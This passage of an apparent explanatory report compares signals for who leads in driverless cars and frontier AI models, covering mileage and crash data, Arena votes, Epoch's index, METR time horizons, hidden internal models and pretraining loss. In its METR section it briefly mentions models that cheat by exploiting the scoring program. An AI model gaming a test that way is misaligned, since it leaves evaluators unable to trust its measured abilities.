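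Two outsiders, Roy and Templeton, put Waymo ahead in April 2017, before the driverless tests were known, so the tests weren't an earlier signal than the best-informed guesses. The tests' advantage was that anybody could check them without deciding which expert to trust.

Rider-only miles were much less useful for predicting growth. Waymo's weekly trips rose 25-fold from May 2023 to April 2025, and eWeek suggested that at this rate Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026. In February 2026 it was providing just over 400,000 a week.

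### Who was ahead in Austin?

In late October 2026 Musk said Tesla's rivalry with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a post about Austin, Texas, with a chart from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that compiles the companies' own mileage reports. Tesla had reported 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor aboard in the week to 18 October. Waymo's figure in the chart was about 406,000 miles a week.

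The figures were real but covered different periods. Tesla publishes its mileage weekly and Waymo publishes about three months after each quarter ends, so the chart compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's average for April to June. Changing the week or the city gives a different leader:

| Comparison | Tesla's miles | Waymo's miles a week, April to June | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, week to 18 October | 438,000 | 406,000 | Tesla, by 8% |
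| Austin, one week earlier | about 337,000 | 406,000 | Waymo, by 20% |
| All cities, Tesla's best week | 558,000 | 3,900,000 | Waymo, sevenfold |

The middle row follows from Lambert's report that Tesla's Austin mileage had risen 30% in a week. Lambert also points out that Waymo drove more weekly miles in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its whole network.

Waymo needed to grow by only 8% in Austin between spring and October to match Tesla there. Its October figures aren't due until about the end of March 2027, so outsiders can't make a fair comparison for five months after Musk's post. Tesla may well have passed Waymo in Austin that week, but it clearly hadn't done so nationwide.

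Tesla's growth gives its supporters a better argument. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the total in July, and *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports the total in early September. By October, Tesla was driving more than 500,000 unsupervised miles in a week. It would catch Waymo quickly if growth like that lasted, but Waymo's own trips show how risky it is to assume that such growth will continue.

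On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. Even if Tesla had matched its best week throughout September and early October, it would have needed about 840,000 unsupervised miles a week from then on to reach 10 million. That is possible at Tesla's growth rate, but the company could also have reached the total by including miles driven with a monitor aboard.

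Mileage also doesn't measure how well the cars drove. "Zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles is weak evidence of skill, because at the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would have about a 29% chance of covering that distance without one. People have only about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive around 14 million miles without one before outsiders could be 95% confident that it was doing better than human drivers.

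Tesla's crash record is hard for outsiders to judge because the company has redacted its crash descriptions. Its Austin service, which began with safety monitors aboard, reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put Tesla's crash rate at 3.5 to almost nine times the human rate, depending on which human figure it used. That comparison is probably too harsh, because IIHS found that most crashes in the federal reports are too minor for a person to report. IIHS used the companies' descriptions to sort the crashes, but outsiders could not do the same for Tesla, which EVXL said was the only operator redacting every description as confidential business information as of February 2026.

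### Where these signals fall short

Rider-only miles count a trip the same way whether a remote worker answered no questions or ten, and the yardstick has the same gap. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, November 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found five cases in the latest federal crash reports where remote operators had intervened. Those reports cover only crashes, so they don't show how often remote workers step in on an ordinary day. No company's mileage figure corrects for remote help.

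Easy routes distort these figures, as they did disengagement rates. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, more than three times as many. The cities in Waymo's data get little snow, and its comparison leaves out freeways. Comparing companies within one city, as Chen and Shladover did, only partly solves this problem, because two fleets in the same city can serve different streets.

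Safety data is published late, and independent studies lag the most. Waymo (2026), published on 24 June, covers data to the end of March. The IIHS study came out in July 2026 but only covers crashes to the end of 2024, when Waymo was much smaller. The best evidence about safety therefore describes the fleet as it was a year and a half earlier.

The evidence is also mostly American. The crash and insurance studies above draw on American reports and claims, so none of them covers a Chinese operator's service in China. Axios attributed the high rankings of three Chinese operators in Autnmy AI's index to their growth outside the United States. Grayson Brulte, a co-founder of Autnmy AI, said he didn't think people recognised how far along the Chinese companies were. An outsider can therefore say with some confidence that Waymo leads in the United States, but it is less certain that Waymo leads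 the world.

Finally, companies that sell driver-assistance products instead, such as Ford and Mobileye, record no rider-only miles. Waymo argues that such products should not be expected to grow into driverless cars, and calls that route a "false summit", according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. The record of carmakers such as Ford and Nissan supports Waymo. Tesla's example doesn't settle the argument. It sold driver assistance for years and then began removing safety monitors in January 2026, but Quartz described its robotaxi software as technically distinct from the version in customers' cars. Still, anyone relying on rider-only miles would have had no warning of Tesla's arrival until a few months before its fleet became one of the larger ones in America.

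### Grading the signals

Lead times in the table below run up to the day a developer met the yardstick. "Cost to fake" is the cost of faking the signal for a company whose system doesn't work well.

| Signal | Who checks it | Cost to fake | Lead time | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised launch date | Nobody, until the date passes | Very low | Up to five years | Ford and Nissan missed theirs; Hyundai promised nothing before 2030 and arrived early |
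| Funding and rich owners | Investors and auditors | Low for a rich company | Up to six years (Cruise) | Argo AI, Uber's unit, Apple |
| Analysts' ranking | The analysts, from public facts | Low | One to five years | The 2017 top ten was barely better than chance |
| Miles per disengagement | The company counts; the state publishes | Low | About four years (Waymo, Cruise) | Tiny counts, narrow definitions, easier roads |
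| Test miles with a safety driver | The company counts; the state publishes | Moderate, because driving costs money | About four years (Waymo, Cruise) | Apple drove 452,744 miles in a year, then cancelled |
| Tests with nobody aboard | Regulators and people on the street | High over long distances, low for one trip | Two to three years (Waymo) | Argo AI and Starsky never opened a paid driverless service |
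| Permit for driverless service | The regulator | Moderate | Months or less | Cruise lost its permits; rules differ by state |
| Rider-only miles | The company counts; trips and crash reports give a partial check | High, and rising with distance | None, as they build up with the service | Cruise; easy routes, remote help, late figures |
| Paid driverless trips | The state in California, the company elsewhere | High | None | Cruise; low fares can raise the count |
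| Crash rate against human drivers | Journal reviewers, IIHS | Very high | Negative: first large Waymo study three years after launch | Few companies publish miles; results depend on the human benchmark |
| Insurance claims | Insurers and the people who claim | Very high | Negative: needs millions of miles first | Studies of Waymo only, with Waymo as a partner |

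## Can public tests and rankings show which AI model is strongest?

Public tests and rankings can show which few released AI models are strongest, but they usually can't rank those few. Three of the best known are Arena, which ranks models by users' votes; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. They mostly cover released models, so a developer with a stronger internal model may not top any of them.

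### Arena: ranking by blind votes

On the website Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question and two unnamed models, chosen by the site, answer it side by side. The visitor then votes that one answer is better, that they tie or that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can favour a company by reputation.

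Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, the share of votes that A should win is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If model A is 39 points ahead of model B, A should win a share of the votes equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, counting a tie as half a win for each model. B should win the other 44%.

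Arena fits all its ratings at once, choosing the set that makes the recorded votes most probable (the Bradley-Terry model), whereas chess ratings change after every game. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the two methods settle on the same ratings, and the standard error after N votes is roughly 400/√N points. By that rule, it takes about 400 votes between two models to show that a 39-point gap is real, and about 25,000 for a 5-point gap.

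Arena's main problem is that votes measure which answer people like, and it collects enough of them that imprecision is a smaller concern. People can judge a birthday poem they asked for, but they may not be able to tell whether a mathematical proof is correct. Users also tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers, so Arena calculates "style-controlled" ratings to remove that effect. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) adds that users differ in how much explanation they want and how many errors they will tolerate, which a single ranking does not reflect.

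### The Epoch Capabilities Index: one score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index addresses two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. Developers rarely test every model on the same benchmarks, and models soon get nearly everything right on older ones.

The method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, resembles item response theory, a technique for estimating students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. It assumes that:

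score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and the original GPT-4's at 1.60. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 1, GPT-5 should therefore score 50% and GPT-4 about 26%. The researchers found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 known scores. Those scores covered fewer than one in five of the possible pairs of 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

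The scale has no natural zero or unit, so someone has to fix two points on it. In the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

The researchers acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The separate scores are more useful to a buyer who needs a model for only one of these jobs. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, funded the research and employs two of the five authors. This is less of a concern because they published their code.

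The ECI's confidence intervals are wide for the top models. In data through mid-June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 (interval 158.43 to 170.30) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 (158.16 to 169.22). The best score had risen by about 1.3 points a month since August 2025, so the gap between the two models was equal to about a week of progress. The intervals extend further up than down, probably because few benchmarks are hard enough to show where such models start to fail. Some of this uncertainty affects both models equally, since they were tested on many of the same benchmarks, but a gap of 0.29 points is too small to show which was better.

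Epoch AI also revises its scores as new results arrive. In its table with models up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. Six months later, the scores for the same two models were 153.43 and 153.75, which put OpenAI ahead of Google.

### METR's time horizon: how long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in terms of human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that this measure and the ECI use similar statistics. Tying the scale to working time makes METR's results easier to interpret but harder to extend to many kinds of benchmark.

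METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model tools and has it attempt each task six times. Staff check for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

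p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t, and β is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

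To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so the model had few chances to fail. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

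The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or about 2.7 doublings. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons have recently been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval covers about ten months of progress.

An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which contains all of Mythos Preview's. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14½ hours to 8 or 20 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, says the results are also noisy because METR estimates human times for many long tasks instead of measuring them. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human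 times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human task times matter. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore good evidence that models are improving quickly. A consistent error also shifts all the models' horizons together, so it affects their ranking less than their estimated hours.

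METR doesn't test every important model either. An August 2026 copy of its page had no estimate for GPT-5.5, whose Pro version had led the ECI since April. METR says its results are not a complete record of the most capable models.

### How long does a lead last?

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for about three weeks. The table below shows the top score among released models from that point, using Epoch's scores and release dates.

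| Top model | Developer | Released | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
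| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | at least 54 |

The eight completed leads lasted a median of about seven weeks. If a government took four months to write a policy around the best model, at least one newer model would usually have overtaken it by then.

Developers kept the lead longer than individual models did, because OpenAI's newer models often overtook its older ones. OpenAI led for seven months in 2025, lost the lead to Google for 23 days, and then held it again for at least six months. So the claim that OpenAI made the strongest released model stayed true longer than the claim that GPT-5 was the strongest model.

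But OpenAI's run depends on some very small gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points. If Anthropic's model had scored slightly higher, the table would show four changes of leading developer in under four months. In 2025, Ho and colleagues also found small gaps. The ten best models in their ranking, which included models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, were within 0.2 units of each other. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the ten were within about four months of progress of each other.

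### What the indexes showed in November 2026

By November 2026 the top two models on the ECI were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Other measures published that month covered Fable 5.2 or close relatives of GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Measure | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places |
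| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Another combination of benchmarks | Fable 5.2 scored 65; Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that people had been paid to do | Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%; GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on about 21% each |
| METR time horizon | Tasks ranked by how long they take people | GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a work week |
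| Epoch's work tasks | Real tasks from Epoch's own staff | None of six models met the standard for an employee, including the ECI's top two |

The testing firm Artificial Analysis and Epoch both combine existing benchmarks, so their indexes should agree. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with a third index, built from different benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The correlation is high partly because the versions range from weak to strong. Even at 0.95, one index typically differs from the other by about 0.31 standard deviations, and the best ECI score was rising by 1.16 standard deviations a year. Two such indexes can therefore differ by about three months of progress on any given model, which is longer than any lead since o1's. They will reliably separate this year's best models from last year's, but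 they can easily rank different models first.

The Remote Labor Index shows a much bigger gap. It counts a project as a success only when judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. Small differences in reliability add up over a long project. If a project had 20 steps and any mistake ruined it, a model that got 95.7% of the steps right would complete about 41% of projects, while a model that got 92.5% right would complete about 21%. On a benchmark that scored each step separately, those two models would look almost equal.

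The Remote Labor Index result comes from Anthropic's own announcement of Fable 5.2, and it compares that model with GPT-6 Astra, not the later GPT-6.2 Astra. It is good evidence that Fable 5.2 was much better than GPT-6 Astra at this kind of work, but it doesn't show which of the ECI's top two models was better.

Another problem, suggested by Epoch's own work tasks and METR's newest results, is that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updates METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. However,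 METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 borderline above the bar, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

The developers' own data show the same gap between test scores and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their staff's real work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The tasks and methods differed, so some of that gap may come from how each company measured. For ranking models, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is the same for every model. Outsiders can't check this because each company tested only its own models on its own work.

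### Picking the best of 27 tries

Arena's worst problem was that developers could report their scores selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Arena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month.

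Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each collect 1,600 votes, the standard error is about 10 points by the rule above, and the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. This error shrinks as the chosen version collects more votes. But if the versions really differ, say because some give longer and friendlier answers, the developer will tend to choose one that suits Arena's voters, and that advantage doesn't shrink with more votes.

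Llama 4 shows how misleading a ranking can be. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model and advertised an Arena score that put it second. That score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which people could not download. When Arena added the released version, it ranked 32nd. Epoch gave Llama 4 Maverick a score of 132.69, below 13 models that were already out.

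Singh and colleagues found other advantages for large companies. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena's voting data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days Arena showed a single company's models up to ten times as often as it ever showed those of smaller developers such as the Allen Institute for AI. Arena also quietly removed 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models had only 47.

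Most of the researchers behind these findings worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They began the study because they thought Arena was showing Cohere's models too rarely. They disclosed this interest, and their co-authors came from Stanford, Princeton and other institutions. Arena also had ties to developers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, lists Google and Microsoft among its supporters. Singh and colleagues thought some of the problems had built up gradually through concessions to large developers, and did not accuse Arena of selling places.

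### Leaked questions and exhausted tests

A model may remember a test's answers instead of working them out if the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Arena has a version of this problem, because a company that sees more of Arena users' questions can train on them. To test how much this helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions in the style of Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found signs that this gain on one test came at the expense of general quality.

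Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, and the older the benchmark is, the longer developers have had to train on its questions, whether on purpose or not. METR reduces this risk by keeping many of its tasks private. When it tests an open-weight model, it uses only computing companies that agree to keep none of the data.

Public benchmarks also stop distinguishing the best models once they all score near the top. MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects from history to genetics, was hard when it came out in 2020, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that scored much above 93% would probably have seen the answers. Lee writes that since 2024 the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be noise. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped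 write a harder replacement called Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on it was 13.4% at its release in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026.

An outdated test is least useful for comparing the top models, which are the ones competing for the lead. MMLU scores can still distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but not one strong model from another.

### What developers choose to report

Developers choose which results to publish when they announce a model. Lee notes that they stopped reporting MMLU scores once the scores stopped improving. That was reasonable, but a company can just as easily leave out a test on which a rival did better. Scores also depend on settings. Many of Epoch's come from the highest "reasoning effort", a setting that lets a model work longer on each question at greater cost, so the model a customer uses may be weaker than the one in the ranking.

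A test's result also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself with the same scaffold for every model, but it takes other results from outside sources that don't use the same scaffold for every model. In those results, differences between scaffolds may explain part of any gap between models.

Independent testers also depend on developers for some of their access. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Its report opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because METR had received confidential information. This requirement doesn't make the estimate wrong, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it, but readers can't tell what the report would have contained without it.

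### What the ranking bodies changed

Arena published a policy in December 2024 that promised to show models at consistent rates, partly, Singh and colleagues believe, because they had complained the month before. They still found large differences the next year. They then called for five reforms:

- Publish every score, including those of private versions.
- Limit the number of private versions, for example to three per developer at a time.
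- Retire open and proprietary models at the same rate.
- Choose match-ups that reduce uncertainty in the ratings.
- List every model that Arena removes.

Arena's organisers disputed the paper, replying that a developer doesn't treat anyone unfairly by submitting more models for testing. After the Llama 4 episode, though, they said Meta should have made clear that it had customised its model, and they updated their rules.

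METR has mostly responded by adding tasks. It enlarged its task set in January 2026, but by its February report the new set was already close to its limit. In March it corrected a calculation error that had affected its published horizons, and in May it added the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

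Each extension to longer tasks costs more than the last. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to attempt one.

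## What can outsiders learn about models that have not been released?

A company's strongest AI model is often one it has not released. Outsiders now have good evidence that such models exist and some idea of how far ahead they are of the company's products, but almost no evidence of how one company's internal models compare with another's.

### How long strong models stay hidden

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For those seven months, outsiders judged the company by weaker models, and any ranking of developers made at the end of 2022 left out GPT-4. After its release, GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year.

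Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, but gave access only to selected organisations. Epoch AI and METR both tested it early, according to notes titled *epoch ai*. Other people had to work from published scores. One analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, converted the jump in the model's capability score into METR's measure and estimated that the model had a 50% chance of finishing tasks that take people 87 hours. That estimate was probably too high, because it is above METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, though METR's tasks were too short to measure such a model well.

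Outsiders have learned of some unreleased models through their output. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 2026) reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

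Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that found it. A weak model can't produce a correct proof of a famous conjecture however much its owner spends, so proofs are about as hard to fake as rider-only miles. But a proof shows only the minimum a model can do. The two companies chose what to publish, and their results are on different problems, so the results don't show which company is ahead. A third company could have an equally strong model and be using it for something else.

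Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The sources were anonymous, and those who wanted a slowdown had a reason to stress how strong the models were.

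Ten days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts that supported part of the story and included three internal models. The scores below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, a report on the charts by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 (2026). They use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic model | Released? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
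| June | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 169.9 |
| August | Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 174.6 |
| August | Internal model | No | 175.8 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 177.4 |
| September | Internal model | No | 181.8 |
| By November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 179.4 |
| November | Internal model | No | 186.3 |

Anthropic took about a month to release a model that beat its internal model from August. By 4 December it had released nothing that matched its internal model from September. The November internal model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the best model on sale. The internal models had gained about 3.5 points a month since August, so Anthropic's customers were using a model about two months behind the one its staff had.

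### How release timing changes who looks ahead

A company that waits before releasing a model shows the public what it could do some time ago. If developers improve at a steady rate, the effect on a ranking is easy to work out:

visible lead of A over B = true lead of A − r × (delay of A − delay of B)

Suppose both companies' models gain 1.3 points a month, the recent monthly rise in the best score on Epoch's index. Company A is truly 3 points ahead, but it releases its models four months after building them, while company B releases after one month. A's three extra months of delay reduce its visible lead by 3.9 points, so B tops the ranking by 0.9 points.

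Very small differences in release delays can change the ranking. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.29 points, about a week of progress, so an extra week of safety testing at one company could have decided which model ranked first.

Something like this may have happened that spring. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI ranked first among released models, and it stayed first for at least two more months. The ranking was correct for models people could buy. Whether OpenAI also had the strongest model overall depends on its own unreleased models, which it didn't disclose.

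A company that releases a model as soon as it is trained looks strongest on the day of the release, when the company may have nothing better in reserve. Outsiders seldom know when a company finished training a model, so they can't correct a ranking for delay. A rival that trusts the ranking may speed up for no good reason. If Anthropic and OpenAI start holding models back for longer, public rankings will become a worse guide to who has the strongest system.

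### What pretraining loss measures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI in November 2026, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, including one it had not released. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on limits that none would cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's figures on 4 December.

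Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens the model had to predict, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower loss and lower perplexity are better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.25, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.125. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as unsure as someone choosing between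 four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the three words 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

OpenAI calls its measure log-perplexity, which is the same thing as loss. It tested 13 released models on a fixed sample of its own private code. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff as saying that the company's codebase is its best test because the code isn't public, so its models haven't trained on it.

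GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 (a perplexity of 2.47), GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 (2.14), and the internal model from November 0.732 (2.08). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The internal model's loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which equals a little over two months of progress at the recent rate or 16 months at the old rate.

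The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He also raises the concern that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Without that correction, comparisons with the oldest models would be distorted more than the recent fall, since the newer models came after the change.

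### Why the two curves can't be laid over each other

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are not on the same scale, so comparing them doesn't show which company is ahead. Anthropic's November internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732, where lower is better. Claude 1, which Anthropic released in March 2023, has a loss of 0.313. If the scales were the same, Claude 1 would have been far better than anything OpenAI had built by the end of 2026, and it plainly wasn't.

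*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Some text is much easier to predict than other text, so a low loss may only mean that the test text was easy to predict.

Loss also depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose another developer's software splits "chocolate" into "choco" and "late". An equally good model gives the whole sentence the same probability, 1 in 64, but spreads it over four tokens instead of three, so its loss is 1.04 instead of 1.39.

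Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three models in a row between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 in November. OpenAI's was also nearly flat for years and then dropped. Both companies' pretraining therefore improved faster in 2026. The shapes don't show which company improved more, because nobody knows how low the loss on either test could go. Even a perfect predictor can't foresee everything a programmer will write, so the loss can't reach zero, and a drop of 0.01 near the lowest possible loss may take more skill than a drop of 0.1 far above it.

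A shared test would solve part of the problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one for all the frontier companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). The tester could also divide the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens, so that splitting "chocolate" in two would no longer change the result. Until somebody does this, loss curves have the same weakness as California's disengagement reports, because each company chooses what to test on and measures its own results.

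### What loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure rewards good results. Pretraining loss doesn't register any of that, and much of the recent progress came from it. These are the figures that Kaplan's charts give for four OpenAI models, according to 机器之心:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
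|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
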